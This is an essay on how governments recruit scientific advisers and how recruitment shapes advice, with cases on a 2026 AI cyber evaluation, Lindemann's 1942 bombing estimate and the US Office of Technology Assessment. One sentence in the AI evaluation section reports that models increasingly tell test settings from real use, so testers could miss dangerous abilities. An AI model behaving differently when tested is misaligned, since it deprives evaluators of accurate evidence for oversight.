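# How governments recruit scientific advisers, and how recruitment affects their advice on emerging technologies

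## Who gives governments technical advice and how they are recruited

Scientific advice to government is the technical knowledge that scientists, engineers and other experts give to public decision-makers such as ministers, legislators and agency heads. It covers subjects such as vaccines, flood defences, weapons, food additives and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Some advisers spend their whole careers in government, while others serve for a few years or attend a few meetings a year. Most countries combine several advisory structures. In *Science Advice to Governments*, a briefing paper for the first global conference on the subject, Wilsdon, Allen and Paulavets (2014) found four in common use: high-level science councils, specialised committees, national academies and chief scientific advisers.

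Expert advice usually reaches ministers through a generalist official, a civil servant hired for broad administrative ability who moves between subjects and usually drafts the advice that ministers read. A specialist is an official or adviser hired for knowledge of a particular technical field. The difference depends more on the job than on the person, so a physicist who spends two years on pensions and the next two on broadband is working as a generalist.

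New technologies strain this arrangement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk useless rules if they act before strong evidence exists and serious harm if they wait. When published evidence is thin, decisions depend more on advisers' judgement, and so on how those advisers were recruited.

### Five routes into government

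An adviser's recruitment route, meaning the way they enter government, determines who pays them, how long they stay, whom they can risk annoying, and how many people stand between them and the decision.

Scientists usually enter government by joining the civil service through a standard competition, often early in their careers, and may stay until retirement. Britain's Government Science and Engineering profession, which covers these staff, has around 10,000 members, according to the UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2025). They are paid on civil service scales, which makes recruitment harder in fields where private firms want the same people. Career scientists know what their department tried last time and why it failed, and job security gives them some protection when they deliver bad news. But their promotion depends on the same hierarchy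 that receives the bad news, and a specialist in a laboratory or analysis unit may be several layers below the minister.

A fixed-term appointment brings someone in for a set number of years, sometimes at higher pay than a permanent post. The UK government, for example, advertises outside the civil service for departmental chief scientific advisers, looking for distinguished scientists or engineers who normally serve three to five years. They rank near the top of the department, advise its ministers directly, and are expected to challenge the department's own evidence. Someone with a university chair to go back to can do that more freely than someone who needs the next promotion. However, newcomers may know little about how departments work, and they leave not long after learning. Open competition is also slow, and governments have legal ways to avoid it. In Britain, departments can use an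 appointment by exception to hire for a limited period without full open competition. In the United States, agencies can use direct-hire authority to fill jobs that have a severe shortage of candidates without the usual ranking of applicants.

Secondment is a temporary government posting for someone who keeps an outside job or funder. Fellowships are similar; in the United States, for example, scientific societies pay researchers to spend a year in a congressional office. Somebody else often pays the salary, so the host gets expertise it could not otherwise afford, and a fellow in a small office may brief the legislator the same day a question comes up. Stays typically last a year or two. A secondee's career depends on the outside employer rather than the department, so if that employer is a company with a stake in the decision, other people will doubt the advice even when it is sound.

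Committee members keep their ordinary jobs and advise the government part-time, usually for a small fee or expenses. In September 2026 the Scottish Science Advisory Council's *New SSAC Members Appointed 2026* (2026) announced eleven recruits, among them a computing scientist, a public health researcher and a physicist who divides his time between a university and the defence firm Leonardo. The eight full members serve for three years, and the three early-career associates initially serve for one. Committee members can speak freely to a minister without risking their livelihood, but they are also further from ministers. The Scottish council, for example, supports a chief scientific adviser, who works with ministers. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* counts over 70 scientific committees and councils in Britain. Ministers need not follow their advice, though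 the UK government asks departments to explain publicly any decision that appears to go against scientific advice.

Political appointees are chosen by a politician and normally leave when that politician does. They are independent of the department but not of the politician who chose them, and access to that politician attracts them more than pay does. The physicist Frederick Lindemann had such access to Winston Churchill, whom he advised during the Second World War, and the Institute for Government describes him as "a notably divisive figure across Whitehall".

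People move between routes. Patrick Vallance served as the British government's chief scientific adviser, a post that usually goes to an outside scientist, and later became a minister. In July 2026 he was named chair of the AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, 2026). Whatever their route, advisers may not speak from their own research. Outside the technical committees, Wilsdon and colleagues point out, governments choose people for deep knowledge of one field and then rarely ask them about it. The work is mostly gathering and translating what other experts know. John Beddington, chief scientific adviser from 2008 to 2013, called himself "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion".

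### Quality and influence

Advice can succeed or fail in its technical quality and in its influence, which are easy to confuse. Technical quality is how accurate the advice was, given what anyone could know at the time, and how well the adviser stated the uncertainty. Influence is whether the advice changed the decision.

The quality of technical advice and its influence on a decision are different things. Suppose a minister must decide whether to pay for a new river wall to replace a town's old one. An engineer studies forty years of water levels and reports a one-in-ten chance that the river will top the old wall in the next ten years, with a plausible range from one in twenty to one in five. Her advice is good but has no influence, because her report arrives a week after the budget closes and nobody opens it. The minister had meant to build the new wall, but he drops the project after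 an old friend tells him over dinner that the existing one will last a century. The friend's advice was worthless, since he had seen the river only once, in a dry summer.

A minister can quote a friend's opinion without having been influenced by it, for example if he had already decided to save money and mentioned the opinion afterwards to justify his decision.

### Why decision-makers use some advice and ignore the rest

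The engineer's report failed because it came late, but advice can also fail for other reasons. The best-known attempt to classify them comes from environmental research. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information has to be salient, credible and legitimate before people act on it. The group restated the argument a year later in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, and the theory became popular among scholars of science and policy.

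Credibility is whether the audience sees the information as technically sound. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information helps with the choice at hand, at the right time and on the right scale. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process that produced the information as unbiased and fair to everyone with a stake. All three are perceptions, and an audience can misjudge how good a forecast is, so credibility is no substitute for a judgement of technical quality.

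Their central claim is that each condition must reach a minimum level, and that more of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific survey, had little effect because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions the scientists chose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had a legitimacy problem in its early years because participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists. Fixing one problem can cause another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science.

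Recruitment affects how credible advice seems. Most decision-makers cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they judge it by who took part, which organisation stands behind it, whether the procedure looked scientific and how the adviser came into government. A committee of professors has high credibility but may be slow. A minister's personal adviser knows exactly which question the minister needs answered, but rivals will call the answer partisan. An engineer on loan from industry may know more than anyone else but still lack legitimacy.

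Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) object in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* that the scheme's concepts are vague and have several meanings, which makes it hard to score an advisory body against them. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* reports on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector. They cared most about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, and ranked credibility and legitimacy much lower. The study covers only one sector, and officials may take credibility for granted if they hear only from advisers who have already been vetted. Still, the result fits the engineer's late report fairly well, and it suggests that closeness to the decision can matter more than scientists like to think.

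### From a test result to a decision

Advice may change before it reaches a minister, even if the minister then reads it and acts on it. A case from April 2026 shows how, and describing it requires three terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a measure that stops an AI model from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon.

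On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, evaluated its hacking ability and published the results as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

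Information can first be lost when testers describe their results in words. "The first model to take over the network" and "it failed seven times in ten" are both true, but they give readers very different impressions. The test conditions matter as much as the score. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

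Next, an official condenses the technical summary into a briefing note, often a page or two for a minister with a dozen other papers to read. Cutting a condition at this stage seems like harmless editing. A generalist may not know that the clause about absent defenders is more important for understanding the result than the headline score.

The minister then decides, and explains the decision in their own words. Within a fortnight of the model's announcement, the institute, the ministers and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had each described the same finding differently. The institute had called the model "a step up" on earlier ones. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed"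 (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They left out the caveat about defended systems. Six days later, in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026), a director at Ofcom, told operators of essential services that the institute had found the model "incrementally more capable", though she went on to call this a clear escalation.

Kendall and Jarvis also left out the conditions on a figure when they wrote that frontier model capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February estimate as 4.7 months, for the length of tasks that models could complete in a narrow set of cyber tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the remaining conditions, which were that the models had to succeed 80% of the time and within a fixed limit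 on how much text they could process. Doubling every 4.7 months means growing about sixfold in a year, compared with eightfold for doubling every 4 months. The ministers may have had a newer figure from the institute, and Mythos Preview turned out to be well above the February trend, but "capabilities" covers much more than the length of hacking tasks.

This probably did little harm to the decision. Kendall and Jarvis asked firms to discuss cyber security at board level, adopt a basic certification scheme and sign up for official warnings, which they said were the same measures as for ordinary attacks. The advice would have been sensible at either doubling rate, and weakly defended firms were the kind of target that the institute had simulated. The missing caveat mattered more for Ofcom's readers, some of whom presumably have defenders watching their networks. It would matter a great deal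 to a minister deciding whether to restrict a model.

### Judging advice afterwards

One way to judge the technical quality of advice is to compare it with what later happened, which works when the adviser gave a definite figure and the outcome is known soon. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two new models then substantially exceeded both trends, so the first estimate understated the pace of progress. A prediction that models will become "substantially more capable" is too vague to check this way.

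The method is hard to apply to most advice. In the river wall example, if ten years pass without a flood, the friend looks wise and the engineer looks like an alarmist, even though she put the chance of a flood in that decade at only one in ten. A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether such a forecast was good. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to tell a careful adviser from a careless one, and governments seldom face the same decision dozens of times. Following good advice also tends to remove the evidence that it was good. If the minister had listened to the engineer and built the wall, no one could have seen whether the old one would have withstood the flood.

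Another way to judge advice is to ask outside experts to review what the adviser knew and how they reasoned from it. Reviewers can credit a well-reasoned forecast even if it turned out wrong. But they need the original documents, which governments often keep secret, and knowing what happened afterwards makes it hard for them to be fair. In security matters, few people may be available to review the advice. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the Institute for Government notes, the chief scientific adviser had to rely on a smaller group of experts with security clearance. Britain's external reviews of how departments use science examine systems and procedures rather than whether particular advice was right.

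Influence is no easier to establish, because a decision has many causes and ministers do not always know, or say, which of them counted. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy trials sway politicians, measured what decision-makers thought of the evidence because the many interacting variables would make it difficult to show an effect on actual decisions. Dated documents help show influence, especially a draft written before the advice arrived.

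Because so much is uncertain, the same four questions are worth asking about every case, from a bombing estimate in 1942 to an American order against two AI models in June 2026. Whom did the government recruit, and how? What did they advise? How good was the advice, given what anyone could know at the time? What did the decision-makers do with it?

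## Britain's wartime science advisers and the 1942 bombing estimate

In early 1942 British ministers and commanders disagreed about how to use their heavy bombers. The air force wanted them for raids on German cities, and the navy wanted more of them over the Atlantic, where German submarines were sinking merchant ships. The choice mattered because Bomber Command, the force that raided Germany, was absorbing about a quarter of the British war effort, according to MIT Technology Review. Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, two scientists who had once been friends, gave conflicting advice. They had entered government in very different ways.

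### How Tizard and Lindemann entered government

Tizard rose through official scientific posts. He ran the government's research department as a senior civil servant, headed Imperial College London, and in 1935 became chairman of the Air Ministry's new Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence. Its members included the physicist Patrick Blackett and the physiologist A. V. Hill. The committee is best known for backing radar, which detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Wilkie (1994), in *Massacre by miscalculation*, credits Tizard, who did not invent radar, with seeing its potential and pushing until Britain had a chain of coastal warning stations in time for the Battle of Britain in 1940. Blackett later argued that the committee also brought senior officers and government scientists much closer together, according to the RAF Historical Society's *Journal 41*.

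Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, sat on the same committee and promoted ideas such as dropping bombs on enemy aircraft from above. According to The Spectator (1961), the other members outnumbered and overruled him. But he had been Churchill's friend since 1921, and he joined the government when Churchill became prime minister in 1940. He headed the Prime Minister's Statistical Section, and by 1942 he was also a minister and a peer, Lord Cherwell. Churchill, who was poor at mathematics according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*, valued Lindemann's ability to explain science simply. Tizard lost his position because of the change of government, though he was still writing to ministers in 1942.

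The government recruited most wartime scientists less personally. Hill wrote to universities asking for lists of their scientists and what each one knew. The resulting Central Register held about 7,000 names, according to the International Churchill Society (2022).

### The Butt Report

Lindemann's position allowed him to commission evidence that the air force did not want. In August 1941, on his initiative, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat named Butt compared bomber crews' reports with more than 600 photographs taken from their aircraft in June and July. According to *The Coming of Area Bombing* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), part of the official history of the bombing campaign, only one in three of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's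 main industrial region. On moonless nights it was one in fifteen.

These figures left out the third of aircraft that had not reported an attack. With those included, only about two in nine of the bombers sent out had come within five miles of their targets. A circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews counted as successful had bombed open country.

Butt warned that a banking aircraft could distort a photograph, and that crews had taken nearly half of the photographs when they were not bombing. Bomber Command's leaders attacked the report anyway. One senior officer suggested that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over the command in 1942, later said that the commanders gave them to their best crews.

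Lindemann told Churchill that even if the figures were inaccurate, they showed how badly the force needed better navigation. Churchill called the report "a very serious paper" and asked Charles Portal, the head of the air force, for proposals. Portal doubted the numbers but accepted that navigation was perhaps his greatest operational problem. Webster and Frankland rate the investigation's service to Bomber Command as "second to none". The advice was sound and candid about its uncertainty, and it changed what the air force worked on. It might not have done so if Lindemann had been less close to the prime minister.

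If crews could not find a factory at night, the air force could either stop bombing Germany or aim at something as large as a town.

### From tons of bombs to people without homes

Seven months later, on 30 March 1942, Lindemann sent Churchill a minute setting out "a simple method" of estimating what bombing could achieve. He wrote that in the German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, one ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings on average and turned 100 to 200 people out of their homes. A British bomber flew nearly 14 missions in its lifetime, and the bombers due over the next 15 months would carry about 3 tons each. Each bomber would therefore drop about 40 tons and make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.

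In 1942, Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, noted that more than 22 million Germans lived in 58 towns of over 100,000 people, which he thought "should be easy to find and hit" with modern equipment. He concluded that if even half of the bombs fell on the built-up areas of these towns, the great majority of their inhabitants, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes.

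Ten thousand bombers dropping 40 tons each makes 400,000 tons. Half of that is 200,000 tons, which at 100 to 200 people per ton would leave 20 to 40 million people homeless, though Lindemann did not write out this last multiplication. The lower figure is about 90% of the towns' population, and the upper figure is nearly double it.

An estimate of more people made homeless than the population contains points to a fault in the method. After a few heavy raids, many bombs fall on rubble, so each extra ton makes fewer people homeless than the last. Webster and Frankland object that 40 tons need not have 40 times the effect of one ton.

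A raid two nights before the minute allows a rough check on Lindemann's estimate of how many people each ton of bombs would make homeless. On 28 March, 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck, a lightly defended and unusually flammable port, in clear moonlight. According to the Government of Canada's history of the air war, they carried 303 tons of bombs and made 15,000 people homeless. That is about 50 people for each ton carried, half of Lindemann's lower figure. Some of the bombs missed, so each ton that hit the town had a greater effect. Lindemann could hardly have had these results when he wrote.

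The most doubtful number was the share of bombs that would land on built-up areas. Lindemann put it at half, which he admitted was an assumption. Six months earlier the Air Staff, the air force's planners, had assumed that only a quarter of the bombers they sent out would attack the target, and Churchill had used the same proportion in reply. Lindemann was presumably counting on Gee, a new radio aid to navigation. But Gee reached only north-west Germany, and the air force expected the Germans to find a countermeasure within six months, while the minute covered 15 months.

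On morale, Lindemann wrote that people seemed to mind losing their home more than losing friends or even relatives, and that Hull had shown signs of strain with only a tenth of its houses demolished. He argued that British bombers could do ten times as much harm to each German town, and that there seemed "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people". No calculation supported this conclusion. J. D. Bernal, one of the scientists who surveyed Birmingham's casualties and morale, described Lindemann's reasoning in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times'* (Bernal, 1961). Morale and production in Birmingham had held up fairly well, and Lindemann inferred that German cities would need much heavier bombing. Someone less committed to bombing could have inferred from the same survey that bombing does not break morale.

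### What Tizard and Blackett disputed

Tizard replied on 20 April with a memorandum to Lindemann and the air minister, Archibald Sinclair. He accepted the estimated effect of each ton of bombs but questioned how many tons would reach their targets. The official programme provided for 8,804 bombers, of which the air force had promised 689 to Coastal Command, its maritime arm. Factories usually delivered no more than 85% of their production targets, so about 7,000 bombers would be left.

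Tizard also noticed that bombers lasted 14 missions on average. If every new bomber flew that many by the middle of 1943, all of them would be lost and the force would be no stronger than at the start of the period. He halved the estimated tonnage to allow for fewer missions and fewer bombers, then halved it again because he thought no more than a quarter of the bombs would find their targets. New radar aids would not arrive until about April 1943.

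| Step | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs carried | 400,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 50% | 25% at most |
| Tons landing on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 at most |
| People made homeless, at 100 to 200 per ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

The table includes totals that neither man wrote out, such as both figures for people made homeless. Tizard instead wrote that each town would suffer three or four times what the Germans had done to Hull and Birmingham, which would be very damaging but would not decide the war. He told Sinclair that he did not "disagree fundamentally" with the bombing policy, but he worried that a force too small to win by bombing would use up aircraft that the navy needed, so that "we may lose the war in other ways".

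Lindemann hardly defended his numbers. He had chosen the round figure of 10,000 bombers partly because the production forecast had been better in March, and partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". He added that the effect on Germany would be "catastrophic" even on Tizard's figures.

Churchill had already received some warning that the estimate was uncertain. In a covering letter on 6 April, Sinclair told him that he and Portal, who both wanted the policy, found the minute "simple, clear and convincing", provided that the bombers arrived on schedule, survived 13 or 14 missions each, put half their bombs on target and did nothing else. Tizard doubted all four conditions.

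According to the novelist C. P. Snow, a scientific civil servant during the war, Blackett independently concluded that Lindemann's estimate was six times too high. Snow wrote that Tizard found it five times too high, although the tonnages in Tizard's memorandum differ from Lindemann's by a factor of four. Snow added that a post-war survey of the damage found the estimate ten times too high, and Wilkie repeats this claim.

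The tenfold figure is hard to trace. Solly Zuckerman, a scientist who studied bomb damage during the war, looked into it for Lindemann's biographer. According to the archive's summary of his reply, Zuckerman (1961), *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead*, the figure originated in a lecture by Blackett, and the American bombing survey's report on housing contained nothing about Lindemann's overestimate. It is safer to treat the figure as Blackett's judgement. In any case, comparing Lindemann's estimate with the actual damage would partly measure how many bombers the government sent elsewhere, and he had assumed that it would send none.

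Both men also underestimated how much damage Germany could absorb, and the official historians partly blame recruitment for this. The Ministry of Economic Warfare, which assessed the German economy, had specialists on many industries but few economists, because it had deliberately preferred practical men of affairs to well-known theorists. It put Germany's stock of machine tools in 1942 at 838,300, when the true number was about 2 million, an error that the argument about tonnages could not have exposed. With so much spare equipment, German industry could lose factories and keep producing.

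### Snow's warning and its critics

Snow told the story in lectures at Harvard in 1960, published as *Science and Government*. He used it to illustrate what he called "closed politics", in which a few people settle technical questions in secret. If a leader trusts one scientist, and nobody else with comparable standing can check the calculations, an error can become policy. Snow thought that when an adviser is "the only scientist among non-scientists, it is dangerous whoever he is". He also thought Lindemann had an advantage because he offered a simple recipe for victory. Tizard was sure the recipe was wrong but had nothing equally simple to replace it.

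Snow's lectures angered Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer. Snow had portrayed Lindemann as an opponent of radar who might have cost Britain the war. Watson-Watt called this "nonsense" and said Lindemann had supported radar all along, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann* (1961). Snow was also careless about the minute. In Wilkie's summary, Snow says Lindemann promised to destroy half the houses in every German town of 50,000 people or more, but this is not in the minute.

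Langworth offers a broader defence in *Frederick Lindemann*, an essay on Churchill's reliance on Lindemann. Langworth argues that Churchill had several scientific advisers, and that Lindemann himself had brought some of his later critics to Churchill's attention. Churchill's private secretary, John Colville, wrote that friends seldom won the prime minister's approval for anything unless the argument itself impressed him. The critics also had their own commitments. Blackett objected on principle to bombing civilians, Tizard wanted more attacks on submarines, and both disliked Lindemann.

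Colville's point has good support. In September 1941 Portal told Churchill that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six months, and Churchill answered that experience showed the effects of bombing to be greatly exaggerated. When Portal made the case again in October, Churchill warned him against unbounded confidence in bombing, especially when people expressed it "in terms of arithmetic". Churchill also circulated Lindemann's minute to the Defence Committee, where the navy could attack it. But the other advisers lacked Lindemann's access to Churchill. Tizard sent his corrections to Sinclair, who supported the bombing, and to Lindemann, whose figures he was correcting. Webster and Frankland conclude that Lindemann had much more influence on Churchill than Tizard did.

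Critics could also be shut out at lower levels. Bomber Command had its own section of civilian scientists, employed by a different ministry so that they could give independent advice. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked there, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the command's secrecy was aimed mostly at people like Blackett rather than at the Germans.

### Whether the estimate changed the decision

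Dated documents show that the Air Staff planned the bombing of German cities in September 1941, before Lindemann's 1942 estimate, which suggests that the estimate did not cause it. The planners used the German raid on Coventry as their yardstick. The Germans had dropped about one ton of bombs there for every 800 people, and the planners calculated that six such attacks would put a town beyond recovery. The plan called for 4,000 bombers to destroy 43 towns with 15 million inhabitants.

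On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before Lindemann's minute, Bomber Command received a directive to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Portal added the next day that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not at targets such as dockyards or aircraft factories. Lindemann's figures did not surprise the Air Ministry. According to the archive's summary of *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley* (1942), written three days after Lindemann's minute, Baker, the ministry's director of bomber operations, compared the figures with an estimate by the air commander Arthur Tedder, found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough.

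Langworth concludes that the minute reinforced the case for a policy the War Cabinet had approved in February but made no difference to it. The official history describes a less settled position. Churchill had allowed the raids to resume, but the Chiefs of Staff could not agree on a recommendation, and the Defence Committee never ruled on the air minister's proposal. On 25 February Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, told Parliament that the use of heavy bombers was under review. The navy was also asking for squadrons. The estimate helped to defend the existing policy when it was in danger of losing aircraft and factory capacity, which is why Webster and Frankland think Lindemann's support was very important.

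The argument over bombing continued, and on 16 April 1942 the government asked a judge, John Singleton, to estimate what bombing could achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. In his May report, Singleton could not decide which estimates of Britain's own lost production were right, or whether the German raids had seriously damaged morale. The head of the navy quoted the report in support of his own case. Singleton was independent of both sides, but he had no technical basis for choosing between experts. Critics found the same weakness in Britain's generalist administrators in 1968.

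The raids themselves had more effect on opinion. On 30 May Bomber Command sent about a thousand aircraft to Cologne and heavily damaged a third of the city. In July Churchill called for more and heavier bombing, though he rejected Harris's claim that it could win the war alone. Bomber Command still had to give up six squadrons to Coastal Command that year. By the end of 1943, according to the historian Antoine Capet, whom Langworth quotes, Coastal Command had enough aircraft to clear the submarines from the western approaches to Britain, so Britain avoided the defeat at sea that Tizard had feared.

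## The US Congress: its technology assessment office and its science fellows

Members of the US Congress heard from many experts in the 1960s, but most of them worked for the president. Government scientists would design a programme, testify in favour of it and then spend the money if Congress agreed. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that Congress had no "independent scientific wisdom and advice" of its own. In a 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher, a Republican, told the House that the expertise of the executive agencies left it "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

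That year Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that would work only for Congress and study the likely effects of new technologies. It opened in early 1974 and closed in 1995, after producing about 750 publications, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, another of Congress's support agencies.

### How the office hired its staff

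A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with equal numbers from each party and a chairmanship that alternated between the two chambers. Politics still affected the office at first. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) describes how several board members placed their own aides on the staff in the 1970s. In 1977 a Republican member resigned from the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolise the office.

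The next director, Russell Peterson, was a chemist and former Republican governor. The heads of the national academies had warned him not to take the job unless he could hire and fire staff. He ended the patronage, although a senator threatened to cut the office's budget in half. Peterson lasted less than a year and a half, partly because Senator Orrin Hatch objected to his plan to study population growth, and his deputy thought his environmentalism got in the way of objective analysis. But the staff stayed independent under his successor, the physicist John Gibbons, who ran the office until he became President Clinton's science adviser in 1993.

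By the end, the office had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* reported that 58% of the researchers had PhDs and that about 40% were temporary, recruited for particular studies. With roughly 50 researchers on fixed-term appointments at a time, the office could bring in new knowledge without waiting for someone to retire. Congress capped the number of employees, at 143 for most of the office's last decade, and managers relied on contractors for subjects that the staff did not know well.

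Many of the permanent staff had trained in more than one field. Keiper mentions a registered nurse with a doctorate in philosophy, and a computer specialist who was also a lawyer and an oceanographer. According to a former employee, people who knew only science often left within months because they disliked the ambiguity of policy work. Gibbons said people trained only in public policy did not fit in well either.

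### How a study worked

A committee's chairman and its senior member from the other party usually requested a study together. The office's board then voted on whether to go ahead. A small team did the research, advised by a panel of 12 to 20 people that might include scientists, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. The panel met two or three times to criticise the work, and nobody tried to make its members agree. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review the draft. The staff decided which criticisms to accept, and the board authorised publication.

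The office put the number of outside panellists and workshop participants at nearly 5,000 a year, while Keiper puts it at perhaps 2,000. Both figures are far larger than the office's staff. Most of these people gave advice without joining the government, much as members of British scientific committees do, but they worked alongside the full-time researchers who wrote the reports.

The office's reports set out options and their consequences without recommending one. This irritated some members, and a leading congressman told the *New York Times* that he wanted "clear strategic advice" instead of a list. The office answered to both parties, and it survived by not making recommendations. A full study took one to two years and cost about half a million dollars.

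The method worked well when Congress had time. In 1983 a committee asked the office to examine the polygraph, or lie detector. The staff reviewed all the available research but did no experiments of their own. They found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees, and concluded that in criminal investigations the test did better than chance but had an error rate that could be considered significant. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of the machines, based in large part on these findings, according to Keiper. Congress benefited sooner from a report on the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers, using the options in it to save several hundred million dollars.

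### Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research towards a defence that would eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the press called Star Wars. OTA expected questions from Congress, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former OTA staff member who became defence secretary in 2015. His contract was worth $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without the board's approval.

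In November 1983, when the work was about half done, Senators Paul Tsongas and Larry Pressler of the Foreign Relations Committee asked for the result before a hearing the following April. Carter's study therefore came out as a background paper, a lesser category that did not go through most of the office's usual procedures.

| | Full assessment | Carter's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One to two years | About a year |
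| Cost | About $500,000 | $29,700 |
| Advisory panel | 12 to 20 people | None |
| Board's role | Approved the start and the release | Received copies the day before release |

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles from space while their engines were still burning. This is a good time to attack because the hot exhaust is easy to see and a single hit destroys all the warheads on the missile, of which there may be ten. A few minutes later the warheads separate, and the defender must find many more targets among decoys. But the weapons have to work at great distance, over enemy territory, in the few minutes before the engines burn out.

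The Soviet Union could shorten those minutes. Its largest missile, the SS-18, burned for about five minutes and stopped at an altitude of 300 to 400 kilometres. The American MX burned for three minutes and stopped at 200 kilometres. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile about the size of the MX, with a 25% smaller payload, could burn out in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere still blocks some kinds of beam. By building new rockets, an enemy could thus cut the defence's time to a fifth of what it had against the SS-18, or less.

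Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it. One reason was that cities are so fragile that few warheads would need to get through. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 long-range land-based missiles, most of them with several warheads. If a defence stopped 99% of the missiles, 14 would still arrive, and at ten warheads each they would cause 140 nuclear explosions. (This calculation is an illustration, not Carter's own.) Bombers and cruise missiles could also avoid the defence.

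He was more careful about a partial defence, such as one protecting American missiles in their silos. Whether that was wise depended on its purpose, which the administration had not made clear, and on side effects such as the Soviet Union building its own defence. He wrote that nobody had built any of the devices to the required specification, even in a laboratory, and that it was unknown whether or when anyone could. The harder problem was to combine working devices into a reliable system that cost less than the Soviet measures to defeat it. He thought older kinds of defence that attacked warheads later in flight might meet modest goals with less technical risk.

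### The attack on the paper and the outside review

Pressler released the paper on 24 April 1984, and the next day Gibbons read long passages of it to the Senate committee. Newspapers and campaigners soon treated it as the official view of Congress's experts, although it was one contractor's work. On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, wrote to OTA asking it to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

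Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, gives the fullest account of what followed. He was hostile to Carter and wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported Reagan's programme. Warner says that a Pentagon study team, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz attacked the paper on technical grounds, but he describes no technical error that they found.

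Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired air force general; and William Perry, a former under-secretary of defence. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons not to withdraw it, and he did not.

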